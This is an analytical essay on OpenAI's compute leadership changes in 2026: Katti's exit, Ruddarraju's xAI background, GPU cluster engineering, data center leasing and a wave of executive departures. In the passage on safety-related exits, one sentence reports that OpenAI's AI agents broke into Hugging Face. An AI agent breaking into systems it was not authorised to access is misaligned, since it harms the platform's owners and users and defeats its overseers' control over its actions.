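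The chip itself seems good. By June, samples were running at the intended speed and power. In August, Friar reported the first measured results, from the public benchmark InferenceX. Running one of OpenAI's open models, Jalapeño processed more text per kilowatt at its peak than the commercial systems in the comparison, and produced each piece of text with less delay. It also did well with two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, so OpenAI hasn't just tuned it to its own models.

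Ho, who led the project and has now taken over GPT-Infra, is enthusiastic about what AI tools can do for expert engineers, but Constantin reports that he said in October that he does not fully trust the models. These views are compatible. A programmer who finds a mistake in an app can send out a fix the same day, but if a chip designer finds one after tape-out, the factory may have to make the chip again, which takes months. A model that is right nearly all the time can save a team a lot of work, but the team still has to check its output, which limits the time saved.

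It also limits what GPT-Infra could have achieved by October. Katti had run it since July, and a customer who began designing a chip that month and worked as fast as the Jalapeño team would reach tape-out around April 2027. Katti may well have signed up customers in three months, but they can't have had much time to find out whether the service works for a whole chip. Jalapeño, the best advertisement for the business, was mostly other people's work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted cheaper computing and approached Ho, whose group was outside Katti's organization.

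GPT-Infra is the part of Katti's year that fits least well with the idea that he had finished his job. Founders sometimes hand over a new business early, but three months is very early, particularly for someone who says he is leaving to build something new when he was already doing that at OpenAI.

### Signed capacity and shared credit

An obvious objection to Katti's account is that signed computing capacity can't train or run models until it is built, which can take years. OpenAI expects the Ohio campus to have its first 800 megawatts in 2028 and to finish construction in 2032, and it says the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing.

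Electricity is the largest of these conditions. The first 800 MW can rely mostly on the existing equipment of AEP, the local utility. Everything after that needs new power plants and lines. The full plan includes 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation, but the first plant, which is now going through the permit process, would generate only up to about 2 GW, according to Data Center Frontier. At 10 GW of generation for every 8 GW of servers, that plant would support about 1.6 GW. Together with the first 800 MW, it would cover roughly 30 percent of what OpenAI has leased.

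AEP's new transmission line, about 50 miles long, needs approval from the state's power siting board. In July the Ohio environmental agency found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species. Large projects often get such requests, which are not refusals. SB Energy also has to raise the money for each phase itself, though the guarantee makes this easier.

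Katti can't fairly be blamed for not having opened the campus. Large sites take at least a year to reach 1 GW, by Epoch AI's count, so nobody who arrived in November 2025 could have signed a new one and had it running by the following October. Katti wrote that OpenAI had "secured" the capacity, which is roughly what a lease does. More exactly, OpenAI secured the right to use the capacity if SB Energy manages to build it. Katti's record is strong for what a person could do in one year, but whether the deals were good will depend on construction that hasn't happened yet.

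The other objection is that many people and organizations shaped these deals. Data Center Frontier was already covering the Ohio campus in March 2026, when SB Energy had the site, a power plan and AEP's help with transmission, but no publicly named tenant. The federal government was making land available. Nvidia then supplied the credit. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan advised SB Energy on finance, and *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes Kirkland & Ellis' work on the lease and the guarantee. The companies' joint announcement quotes Altman, Huang, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and an SB Energy chief, but not Katti.

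The missing quotation proves very little, since companies nearly always quote their chief executives. The timing helps Katti's case more. He took charge of Stargate in March, and by August the campus had gained the tenant, lease and guarantor it had lacked. Constantin credits him with overseeing the project for OpenAI. He seems to have brought OpenAI into a campus that others had already planned. Altman presumably had to approve a commitment of that size, and SB Energy already had a landlord's relationship with OpenAI in Texas, which must have made the talks easier.

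The Georgia project may be better evidence of Katti's own work, because OpenAI led it instead of joining someone else's project. Even there, he had the help of Chris Malone's data center engineers until Malone left in August, and the site is much smaller than the one in Ohio.

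## The case for Uday Ruddarraju as sole head of compute

When Katti left, OpenAI had far more computing capacity under contract than in operation. Much of the work over the next few years will be turning those contracts into clusters that can train a model without constantly breaking down. The basic case for putting Ruddarraju in charge of the whole compute organization is that he has already done this at xAI, on a schedule he himself had thought impossible. The main doubt is that a large part of the job isn't engineering.

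### Ruddarraju's career before OpenAI

Ruddarraju studied computer science at the Chaitanya Bharathi Institute of Technology in Hyderabad and interned at Amazon's cloud business while a student, according to Outlook Business' *Who Is Uday Ruddaraju?* He moved to the United States in 2011 for a master's degree at the University of Minnesota, as Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad’s Ruddarraju from CBIT is OpenAI Compute CTO* (2026) reports, and worked at eBay from 2013 to 2018. He then spent nearly six years at the stock-trading company Robinhood, where he rose from staff engineer to head of infrastructure, according to Morris's *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role*. After Robinhood, he became head of infrastructure engineering at xAI and at X, Musk's social network.

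At a company like eBay or Robinhood, infrastructure work mostly means keeping a busy service running. Customers send millions of small, largely unrelated requests, so if one server fails, another can take over and hardly anyone notices. Training a large AI model, by contrast, is one enormous calculation in which all the machines depend on one another.

Ruddarraju worked on that problem at Colossus, the cluster xAI built in a closed factory in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI planned to have 100,000 GPUs running in four months. News India Times' *xAI’s head of Infrastructure Engineering resigns; joins OpenAI* quotes his farewell post, in which he wrote that when he joined he thought everyone was "absolutely nuts" to attempt this, "especially without a fully functioning site".

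xAI built Colossus in 122 days, according to Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said 19 days in an interview covered by HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It*, but that apparently covers only the last stage, from the arrival of the first racks to the start of training. Both accounts come from interested parties, since Nvidia made the chips and Supermicro, which supplied servers, sponsored Kennedy's tour. Still, 122 days matches Ruddarraju's four months, and either time is very fast.

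Profiles of Ruddarraju give two compatible GPU counts for his work on Colossus. NDTV's *Elon, His Teams Are* gives more than 200,000, while Constantin writes that Ruddarraju worked on a 100,000-GPU training run for Grok 3, one of xAI's models. Ruddarraju wrote that the team deployed 100,000 GPUs and then doubled that. Some of the second 100,000 may have joined the Grok 3 run before it ended. Neither figure includes Colossus 2, a separate Memphis site that xAI started in March 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*. Ruddarraju left that July, so he saw at most its first four months.

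It's hard to tell how much he contributed to the speed. By his own account, other people already believed in the four-month target when he arrived, but he did not. But he led infrastructure engineering and reported directly to Musk while the cluster went from a half-ready site to a finished training run, and very few people have had a job like that.

### Training on 100,000 GPUs

To train a model on many GPUs, engineers give each one a share of the calculation. After each step, the GPUs exchange results so that they all start the next step from the same version of the model. None can continue until the last result arrives, so one congested cable can hold up the whole cluster. *MRC & MSCCL++* (2026), a presentation on networks for such clusters, describes single jobs with more than 100,000 GPUs in which each round of communication is only as fast as the slowest transfer.

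The network itself is a huge machine. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, a paper on networks at OpenAI and Microsoft, takes as its example 100,000 GPUs that each have a connection of 800 gigabits per second. If half of them send data to the other half at full speed, the network has to carry 40 million gigabits per second. No single switch can handle that, so engineers arrange switches in layers. The number of GPUs they can connect at full speed depends on how many ports each switch has. With 64 ports:

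Two layers: 64² ÷ 2 = 2,048 GPUs

Three layers: 64³ ÷ 4 = 65,536 GPUs

A cluster of 100,000 would need a fourth layer, and every layer adds cables, electricity use and parts that can fail.

At this scale, hardware fails often. If each GPU, together with the parts around it, breaks down once every five years (43,800 hours), a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have a failure about every 26 minutes. Because the GPUs work in step, a single failure can stop the run, and engineers have to restart it from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If they save a checkpoint every ten minutes, the average failure loses five minutes of work, so the cluster wastes about 19 percent of its time, not counting restarts. Saving every two minutes cuts that to about 4 percent.

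Storage matters because the system has to take in a huge amount of data every couple of minutes without making the GPUs wait. A checkpoint, which stores the numbers a model learns in training, can exceed ten terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

Some failures are harder to find. A damaged chip may keep running but return wrong numbers, and engineers may not notice until the model stops improving. Software can also be at fault. *MRC & MSCCL++* cites a study of 180,000 network switches in which bugs caused 17 percent of the failures.

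Large GPU clusters are also hard to power. Nvidia rates the H100, the GPU that xAI first installed at Colossus, at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling or other equipment. The GPUs tend to stop calculating at the same time to exchange data, then start again together, so the load can swing by tens of megawatts within seconds. Generators and local grids handle these swings badly, and operators often need batteries or special software to smooth them out.

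By September 2024 such problems were already pushing companies to spread training over several sites. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) argued that power, permits and construction times were bringing training at a single site close to its limit as the leading clusters reached 100,000 GPUs.

### OpenAI and the July 2026 promotion

Ruddarraju joined OpenAI in July 2025 with Mike Dalton, who had also worked at Robinhood and xAI. NDTV reports that OpenAI expected both men to work on Stargate, which Ruddarraju described to Wired as "a high-stakes infrastructure challenge". He therefore had 15 months' experience of OpenAI's data center program before he took over from Katti. Morris gives Ruddarraju's first title as head of compute and infrastructure, which sounds similar to Katti's job. The titles don't show how he and Katti divided the work.

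In the LinkedIn post announcing his promotion to CTO of compute, Ruddarraju wrote that his team had worked "to bring capacity online quickly and reliably" and had built the computing, network and storage systems needed to train models such as GPT-5.6. To bring capacity online after crews connect the racks, engineers have to run them at full load, find and replace the faulty parts, and install the software that assigns jobs to machines. A few bad links can make a cluster unusable for a large training run, even if it still works well for answering users' questions.

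OpenAI has published one of its solutions to the network problem. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (May 2026) introduces Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths instead of sending it along one, and routes around any link or switch that fails (The Decoder, *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, and NVIDIA*).

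MRC uses a different network layout. Engineers split each GPU's connection into thinner ones that lead to separate sets of switches. If they split it eight ways, a switch with 64 ports becomes a switch with 512, and two layers can connect 512² ÷ 2, or about 131,000 GPUs, without a third or fourth layer. Converge Digest's *Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Redesigns Ethernet for 100,000-GPU AI Clusters* reports that OpenAI's largest training systems already use MRC, including Oracle's machines at Abilene. Ruddarraju's personal role in MRC is unclear, but he included the network among the systems he credited to his team.

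The promotion caused some confusion. In late August, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* reported that OpenAI had appointed an unnamed CTO for computing capacity. TechRadar repeated this a week later in an article that named Ruddarraju as head of the data center team. In October, Constantin described him as someone OpenAI "would not name in August".

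But the appointment was public by July 19, when Kulkarni (2026), in *Uday Ruddaraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*, quoted Ruddarraju's LinkedIn post announcing it. South First's *Hyderabad-born techie Uday Ruddarraju named new CTO of OpenAI Compute* (2026) reported the next day that K. T. Rama Rao, an Indian politician, had publicly congratulated him. Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes*, also named him in August. OpenAI may have declined to give reporters a name that month, but there is no reason to infer anything from that.

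### The argument for a single technical head

The Information reported in March that design, partnerships and site management were split among separate groups. Work can go wrong whenever it passes from one group to another.

Suppose the people who sign contracts find two 200-megawatt buildings a few miles apart. The two are as good as one 400-megawatt building for answering users' questions, because each can work alone. They may be much worse for a training run whose GPUs have to exchange data constantly, and making them usable for one could take new fiber-optic lines and months of software work. The engineers who run training jobs would see this immediately, but they can't do much about it if they first see the contract after someone has signed it.

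Negotiators also need information from the people who operate clusters, who learn which suppliers deliver faulty equipment and which delays matter most. They can use this when they write penalties into the next contract. One executive over both groups can quickly decide whether a cheaper site is worth the extra engineering, and speed matters because a finished gigawatt of capacity is expensive to leave idle.

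Most of this argument is inference. OpenAI's spokesperson gave no reason in October for choosing a single head. The closest thing to an official rationale is OpenAI's August statement that it had reorganized infrastructure "to support the scale and pace of our work", which could apply to almost any reorganization. Ruddarraju's July post offers more support. He wrote that the problems get harder as OpenAI grows and require "innovating across every layer (literally) of the stack", and he listed manufacturing and civil, mechanical and electrical engineering alongside software. He wrote the post to recruit engineers, not to seek Katti's job. But if the work does range from construction to software, it helps if the person in charge can understand most of it.

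Colossus is the best evidence that a short chain of command works. Ruddarraju called reporting to Musk and learning directly from him "the best part about working at xAI". He also has a colleague from xAI in a key post, Brent Mayo, who runs building and delivery at OpenAI.

I think the comparison is limited, though. xAI was filling one site, for its own use, with one company's GPUs. Most of OpenAI's sites belong to landlords and cloud companies that have their own lenders and schedules, and Ruddarraju can't order SB Energy's contractors to work through the weekend. His record is good evidence that he can get a cluster running once a building has power, but weaker evidence that he can get a partner to finish the building. His experience will probably help most on the Georgia project, which OpenAI leads itself.

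Having a single head also has drawbacks. When one group buys capacity and another runs it, the second has reason to complain if the first buys the wrong thing. Ruddarraju now oversees both, so such complaints may not reach anyone above him. And the more one person oversees, the more disruptive it is if that person leaves. The Next Web notes that companies selling shares to the public usually have to disclose their dependence on key people, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner.

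### The commercial partnerships

The more serious doubt is whether Ruddarraju can do Katti's half of the job. He told Bloomberg that he must now spend more time on the commercial side, which implies that he had not spent much on it before. His posts at Robinhood, xAI and X were all in engineering. He must have dealt with suppliers at xAI, but ordering servers is very different from negotiating a 20-year lease guaranteed by Nvidia.

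In August, after Chris Malone left as data center chief, The Next Web argued that losing someone in that role is worse than losing a head of sales. A data center program depends on relationships with utilities, planning authorities, builders and grid operators, and those relationships belong to individuals. Getting a grid connection takes years, and a new executive can't replace a lost contact in one quarter. OpenAI's commercial work has also spread into new areas such as electricity trading, which the company advertised for someone to lead in August.

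Katti's business leaders are staying, which offers some reassurance, but Constantin doesn't name them, so outsiders can't judge how senior they are or which deals they worked on. The commercial side had also lost a leader earlier that year. Peter Hoeschele, who ran the contracts with cloud and chip companies in March, was gone by April. Munene reports in *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses* that OpenAI planned to divide his work among existing leaders and not replace him directly. Some of those who stayed may therefore have had their present duties for only about six months when Katti announced his exit.

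Katti's own record is a better reply. He also came to OpenAI as an engineer, and nine months later OpenAI had a lease on one of the largest data center campuses anyone has planned. He had advantages that Ruddarraju lacks, having founded two companies and been a senior executive at Intel. But his year at OpenAI suggests that a capable engineer can learn this work quickly with good lawyers, bankers and dealmakers around him. Ruddarraju can also consult Katti, at least while Katti remains an adviser.

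OpenAI already has contracts for several years of construction, so the doubt about Ruddarraju is weaker than it would be if most of the company's deals were still to be made. Many of the coming disputes with partners will be about whether equipment works and when a building is ready, and he is well suited to handling those. He is less obviously suited to financing later phases in Ohio, or to talks with Nvidia about guaranteeing the second half of that campus.

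### Ruddarraju's first weeks in charge

By early December, Ruddarraju had been running compute without Katti for less than three weeks. Apart from his remarks to Bloomberg, he does not seem to have made any major public statement since October 14, and OpenAI has not publicly attributed any large decision to him.

OpenAI has continued to add capacity. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* on November 16 that the cloud company TensorWave would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity over six years. Contracts of this size usually take months to negotiate, so much of the work probably happened under Katti, before Ruddarraju took over.

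The deal is small compared with the 8 GW in Ohio, but it gives OpenAI a place for AMD chips, which Nvidia's rights largely keep out of the Ohio campus. Using AMD chips also adds work for Ruddarraju's engineers, who have to get OpenAI's software running well on them. They have a head start on the network, because MRC already runs on AMD's network cards.

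## The view that a change of strategy reshaped Katti's job

Between early 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI changed its strategy for getting computing capacity several times. It also kept reorganizing its infrastructure leaders, and several of them left. On this view, Katti's departure is the latest of these, and he left because OpenAI wanted different work from its infrastructure chief by October 2026 than when it hired him.

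Journalists have made this argument about people who left before Katti. In April, The Information reported the departure of three Stargate leaders under a headline that included the phrase "Latest Shakeup to Data Center Strategy". The Next Web wrote in August that Chris Malone's job as data center chief "changed underneath him". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Brockman has similarly described departures elsewhere in the company as a change of corporate focus.

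Nobody seems to have argued that a change of strategy reshaped Katti's job. Constantin mentions the earlier infrastructure exits when reporting Katti's departure but doesn't blame strategy for it. The case therefore depends on how well a change of strategy explains those exits and on whether Katti's duties changed in the same way.

### Giving up ownership

After the Stargate announcement in January 2025, OpenAI set out to build its own data centers. Employees searched the country for sites that could each support 800 MW to 1.2 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. They preferred sites where much of the power would be available in 2026 and 2027. torre.news' *This Meta alum has spent 10 months leading OpenAI's nationwide hunt* (2025) reports that Keith Heyde led the search. Executives also discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would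 build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI.

The plan failed mainly because of financing. OpenAI would have had to pay a large premium to borrow on its own, while lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, each extra percentage point of interest on a site financed entirely with debt would cost about $440 million a year per gigawatt. *OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele leaves the company* (2026) gives a second reason, the difficulty of working through a joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle.

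OpenAI and Oracle instead agreed to develop 4.5 GW together and, according to Tom's Hardware, to share any cost overruns and savings. So OpenAI can bear some of the construction risk even when it rents.

The Milam County site in Texas was OpenAI's last serious attempt in this period to own a data center. OpenAI hoped it would be the first one it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's team went to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son. Under the compromise they announced in January, SoftBank's company SB Energy builds and operates the site and OpenAI controls the design, including the cooling, the racks, the power equipment and how the chips form clusters.

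Katti joined OpenAI a few weeks after those trips. Tom's Hardware describes his mandate as developing OpenAI's own data center designs, so that future deals would fit the hardware it wanted. He also oversaw the choice of chips and the long-term plan for compute. This means OpenAI had largely given up on owning data centers before he arrived, so that change can't have taken away the job he accepted, and it is a large part of why the job existed.

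### Renting more, then leasing

By March 2026 OpenAI had decided to rent more servers from cloud companies, and the team planning its in-house data centers had lost priority, according to Deep News. Deep News says OpenAI had recently given up on building, while the report on Hoeschele's exit dates that change to 2025. Both may be right, since the financing problems came in 2025 but OpenAI didn't settle the Milam County dispute until January.

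That same month OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its use of the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW. OpenAI said it "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations" (Oladimeji, 2026, *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset*). It said it had more than half a dozen sites under development, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin where the first steel beams had just gone up.

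In April, news broke that OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the data center builder Nscale. OpenAI had explored using up to 8,000 GPUs there in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. It said it was waiting for the "right conditions" for a long-term investment. Munene writes that the pause was reportedly due to high energy prices and regulation. Britain was also still debating copyright rules for AI training. OpenAI had described its commitments to the British government as non-binding, so it could pause without breaking a contract.

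OpenAI wasn't the builder at Abilene or in the UK, so its decisions there weren't retreats from building. It rents Abilene through Oracle, and in Britain it was going to pay to use other companies' machines. The UK project was also small. At Abilene's ratio of about 3 kilowatts per GPU, its 31,000 GPUs would need roughly 93 megawatts, about 1 percent of what OpenAI later leased in Ohio. These decisions are better evidence that OpenAI was being choosy about locations than that it had changed its basic approach.

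The clearer change came in the summer, when OpenAI moved back toward more control. It led the design of a site for the first time, the $30 billion one in Georgia. A TechRadar headline puts the site at 3.2 GW, well above what its price suggests, so the $30 billion probably leaves out the chips and perhaps some of the power supply. If the 3.2 GW figure is right, Ohio and Georgia alone come to more than 11 GW.

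On August 24, a week after OpenAI announced the Ohio lease, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was reviving projects to lease entire facilities. The Next Web interpreted this as a move from construction toward procurement. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Data Center Chief Departs Amid Latest Leadership Shake-Up* (2026) linked Malone's exit to a shift toward cloud providers.

I think both accounts compare August with the wrong starting point. Leasing does involve less construction than the original plan for Stargate, but by March OpenAI had already moved from building data centers to renting servers from cloud companies. Leasing a whole facility gives OpenAI more to do than renting servers, because the building comes empty and OpenAI has to arrange for servers to be bought, connected and kept running, which a cloud company would otherwise handle. If the revival of leasing changed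 anyone's job at OpenAI, it should have created more technical work as well as more contracts.

### How the reporting lines changed

Before Katti arrived, Peter Hoeschele and Chris Malone ran separate data center teams and each reported to Brockman. OpenAI organized these teams by project, which makes sense for a company building a few sites of its own, because each site needs people who can handle land, power and construction together. The arrangement works less well for a company that uses many sites owned by other firms, because negotiators for different projects may compete for the same supplier's servers, and the people writing one contract may never learn what others learned from the last.

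In March OpenAI reorganized the work by function, into teams for design, partnerships and site management. Hoeschele's partnership team was called Epic internally, short for Ecosystems and Partnerships for Industrial Compute. Malone shared the design team with Adrian Caulfield, a former Microsoft engineering head. Nick Saddock, a former data center director at Google's parent company, took the site team and filled the vacancy Heyde had left.

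All three teams were now under Katti. Only a week earlier, Bloomberg Law had written that the task of carrying out OpenAI's building plans fell "in part" on him.

Ruddarraju became CTO of compute in July. By late August Malone had left, and OpenAI had divided his work among Ruddarraju, Brent Mayo and Spas Lazarov, a former Apple director.

| Date | Reporting to Brockman | Katti's position | Ruddarraju's position |
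|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hoeschele and Malone, then also Katti | New head of infrastructure | Head of compute and infrastructure |
| March 2026 | Katti and Richard Ho | In charge of Hoeschele, Malone, Caulfield and Saddock | Same title |
| July 2026 | Probably still Katti and Ho | In charge of Malone's group, and now GPT-Infra | CTO of compute |
| August 2026 | Probably still Katti and Ho | Still in charge of Stargate | CTO of compute, leading the data center team |
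| October 2026 | Probably Ruddarraju and Ho | Leaving, to become an adviser | In charge of the whole compute organization |

It isn't clear whom Ruddarraju reported to before October. According to Morris, his title in his first year was head of compute and infrastructure, but Deep News doesn't mention him when describing the three teams of March. He may have run the engineering of working clusters as a separate group or worked under Katti all along.

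When Malone left, OpenAI told CNBC that it had reorganized infrastructure "earlier this year", according to Outlook Business, and told TechCrunch that it had done so "recently". It could have meant March, July or both.

### The people who left before October

Five infrastructure leaders left in the first eight months of 2026, and strategy explains some of their departures better than others.

Heyde had left by mid-March. The Org's *Keith H* lists him as director of industrial compute and physical infrastructure, and he had overseen the physical construction of Stargate's data centers. His exit fits the argument best, because he had spent much of 2025 looking for places where OpenAI could build, and then OpenAI mostly stopped trying. Saddock took over a different kind of job, pressing other companies to finish their buildings. Even so, Heyde doesn't seem to have given a reason for leaving.

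Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan left in April. Hoeschele had helped to start Stargate, Hemani worked on compute strategy and business development, and Saharan was another leader in the compute organization. Early reports, which Munene repeats, said all three were joining the same unnamed startup. But Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) soon named Meta, citing people familiar with the matter. Outlook Business' *The Stargate Shift* also gives Meta as their destination, and Constantin still gave it as Hoeschele's in October. They almost certainly chose Meta, and someone may have changed "the same company" to "the same startup" in the early reports.

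Heyde's destination is less certain. Constantin writes that Hoeschele left for Meta with two colleagues, and that Data Center Dynamics names them as Heyde and Hemani. Bloomberg names Hemani and Saharan. Heyde had worked at Meta before OpenAI, so he may well have gone back, which would mean four people left OpenAI for Meta. But Deep News reported his exit in March without saying where he was going.

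The change of strategy explains Hoeschele's case less well than it seems to. OpenAI did abandon the kind of project he had helped to launch, but it then put him in charge of commercial partnerships, and a company that rents its capacity depends on those more than ever. He clearly lost his direct reporting line to Brockman, since he now reported to an executive who had arrived only a few months earlier. That is a good reason to look for another job, but it has more to do with rank than with whether OpenAI builds or rents its capacity.

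Meta's hiring is another explanation. The Information discussed the April exits alongside an "intensifying war for data center talent", and Outlook Business described Meta as recruiting aggressively for its data center expansion. If Meta offered enough money, the three might have left even under the old strategy. Both explanations could also apply, because people who like building data centers have less reason to refuse an offer from Meta if their own employer has stopped building them.

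Malone joined in March 2025 and left in August 2026. Oladimeji describes his background as nearly 12 years at Google and nearly five at Meta, mostly in data centers. Neither Malone nor OpenAI gave a reason for his departure, and he hadn't said where he was going.

The Next Web argues that OpenAI had already broken up Malone's job and given the revived leasing work to other people. The first claim is better supported, since OpenAI put him under Katti, gave him a co-leader for the design team and promoted Ruddarraju the month before Malone left. TechRadar, citing the Journal, treats the change in his boss from Brockman to Katti as a warning sign a few weeks before his departure, but it happened at least five months before. If Malone saw the change as a demotion, he still stayed for months afterward.

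The strategic half is weaker. Malone was a data center engineer, and his skills should have become more useful when OpenAI took on the first site it designed and led itself. The Next Web also suggests a simpler explanation, that people on a project this intense tend to leave once they have earned their shares. It sensibly adds that the lack of a stated reason "proves nothing either way".

### Katti's duties after July

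The best evidence that the argument applies to Katti is the change in roles by July. From that month, his title reportedly covered compute strategy and GPT-Infra, and Ruddarraju had become CTO of compute. By the end of August, Ruddarraju was also leading the data center team. When OpenAI hired Katti, Brockman had said he would work on "designing and building" its infrastructure, but less than a year later other people were running much of that work.

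This looks a bit like what happened to Malone, who left after OpenAI split up his technical work. Katti announced his exit about three months after Ruddarraju's promotion. Ruddarraju's praise for Katti's work on "commercial partnerships" also fits the idea that Katti had become mostly a dealmaker. An engineer who had spent years running a research lab might have enjoyed that less, or decided that if he was going to spend his days on financing and contracts, he would rather do it for his own company.

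But the reorganizations gave Katti much more responsibility than they took away. He arrived as one of several people reporting to Brockman, and by March he was responsible for Hoeschele's and Malone's groups and for Stargate. In late August, after OpenAI had divided Malone's work, Oladimeji still described him as overseeing Stargate, and Constantin credits him with both the Ohio and Georgia projects. Those were the largest campus OpenAI had planned and the first it had designed for itself. It would be strange to call Katti sidelined while he was in charge of both.

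Malone's experience is therefore a poor guide to Katti's. When OpenAI moved Malone's group under Katti, Malone got a new boss between himself and Brockman, which can explain why he was unhappy. The same change gave Katti a bigger organization.

OpenAI's August strategy also suited Katti. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had hired him so that future deals would fit its own designs, and the Georgia project was the fullest example of this so far. Leasing in Ohio required someone who understood chips and could also negotiate with a landlord and a guarantor. There is no public sign that OpenAI changed strategy again between August and October, so it is hard to identify a change that might have pushed him out.

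No source gives strategy as his reason for leaving, either. His farewell post, which Kumar quotes at length, doesn't mention a narrower job or a disagreement about building and leasing, though farewell posts rarely mention such things. But reporters had been using unnamed insiders to write about OpenAI's infrastructure strategy all year, and none seems to have found anyone who explained Katti's exit this way.

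The GPT-Infra role could support either side. OpenAI may have given Katti a small new business as a polite way of moving him out of the main one, or he may have asked for it, since he had founded companies before.

The July changes may even have resulted from Katti's plans. If he told Brockman in early summer that he wanted to start something new within the year, OpenAI would have had good reason to promote Ruddarraju, give him the data center team and leave Katti to finish the Ohio and Georgia deals. To outsiders, this would look the same as a company taking technical work away from an executive who later quits. There is no direct evidence that they had this conversation, but the order of events fits this explanation just as well.

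Knowing who Ruddarraju reported to would help to distinguish these possibilities. Constantin describes the October change as putting compute and infrastructure "under one executive", which suggests that the two men had been running them side by side. If Ruddarraju had reported directly to Brockman since July, then Katti had lost authority over part of the work. But if he reported to Katti, his promotion mostly gave Katti a stronger deputy, and the claim that OpenAI had reduced Katti's job is weak.

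## The view that the departure is part of an executive exodus

Outside infrastructure, OpenAI also lost the people who ran its products, operations, sales and safety between April and August 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) called the departures a "months-long leadership exodus", and TechRadar's headline about the exit of Chris Malone, the data center chief, used the phrase "exec exodus".

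The strongest version of this argument rests on timing. Executives have more reason than usual to stay just before a listing, since they may soon be able to sell their shares easily and new investors like to see a stable team. If many leave anyway, something about the company is probably driving them out, whatever reasons they give publicly. Katti seems to fit this pattern. He stayed for about a year, and his plan to "build something new" is almost word for word what Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, had said two months earlier.

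Most of this coverage is from July to early September, before Katti's announcement, so its writers weren't trying to explain his exit.

### The exits outside infrastructure

The five best-known exits happened within four months of each other:

| 2026 | Executive | Post | Reason given | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 17 | Kevin Weil | Head of OpenAI for Science | OpenAI was merging his group into others | Model, product and infrastructure teams |
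| Early July | Fidji Simo | Chief executive of applications | Chronic illness | Mostly Greg Brockman |
| July | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety | A reorganization, according to press reports | One executive for research and safety |
| August 11 | Brad Lightcap | Special projects | To "start something new" | Unclear |
| August 13 | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | "To pursue other opportunities" | Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz |

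Weil had been chief product officer before he took over the science group. Bill Peebles, who ran the video app Sora, announced his exit the same day, a few weeks after OpenAI said it would discontinue the app, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Peebles argued that research like Sora needs room away from the company's main plans. A third executive, Srinivas Narayanan, reportedly told colleagues he wanted more time with his family.

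Simo was the biggest loss in terms of formal responsibility, with two thirds of the organization reporting to her (Hinchliffe, 2026, *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*). Her illness got worse during a medical leave that began in April, and she became a part-time adviser (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*). Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, also gave up her post for health reasons.

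Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that Heidecke left as OpenAI put research and safety under one executive. A few weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios lists other departures from related work, including those of Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year.

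Lightcap had been at OpenAI since 2018 and had given up the chief operating officer's job in April. In *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, Forlini (2026) considers his exit the most significant of the departures because he had set up so much of the company, including its first finance, legal and partnership teams. Dresser had joined only in December 2025. She called leaving a "difficult decision" in a LinkedIn post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026).

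The reasons for the departures have little in common. Simo and Rouch were ill, which isn't evidence of whether OpenAI is a good place to work. Weil and Peebles ran projects that OpenAI was merging or closing. Lightcap's and Dresser's reasons are vague enough to fit almost any explanation, so a shared cause is hardest to rule out in their cases.

Reports from early December on OpenAI's finances don't mention any exits at this level after Katti's. That is only weak evidence that there were none, since the reports weren't about departures.

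### How the press counted

In late August The Next Web counted seven senior people "gone or replaced since April". Its article names only six: Weil, Simo, Lightcap, the head of safety, Dresser and Malone. It also mentions Rajic, the new hire who replaced Dresser. The writer may have counted Rajic as a departure or meant someone the article doesn't name. The list leaves out Peebles, Narayanan and the three Stargate leaders who left in April.

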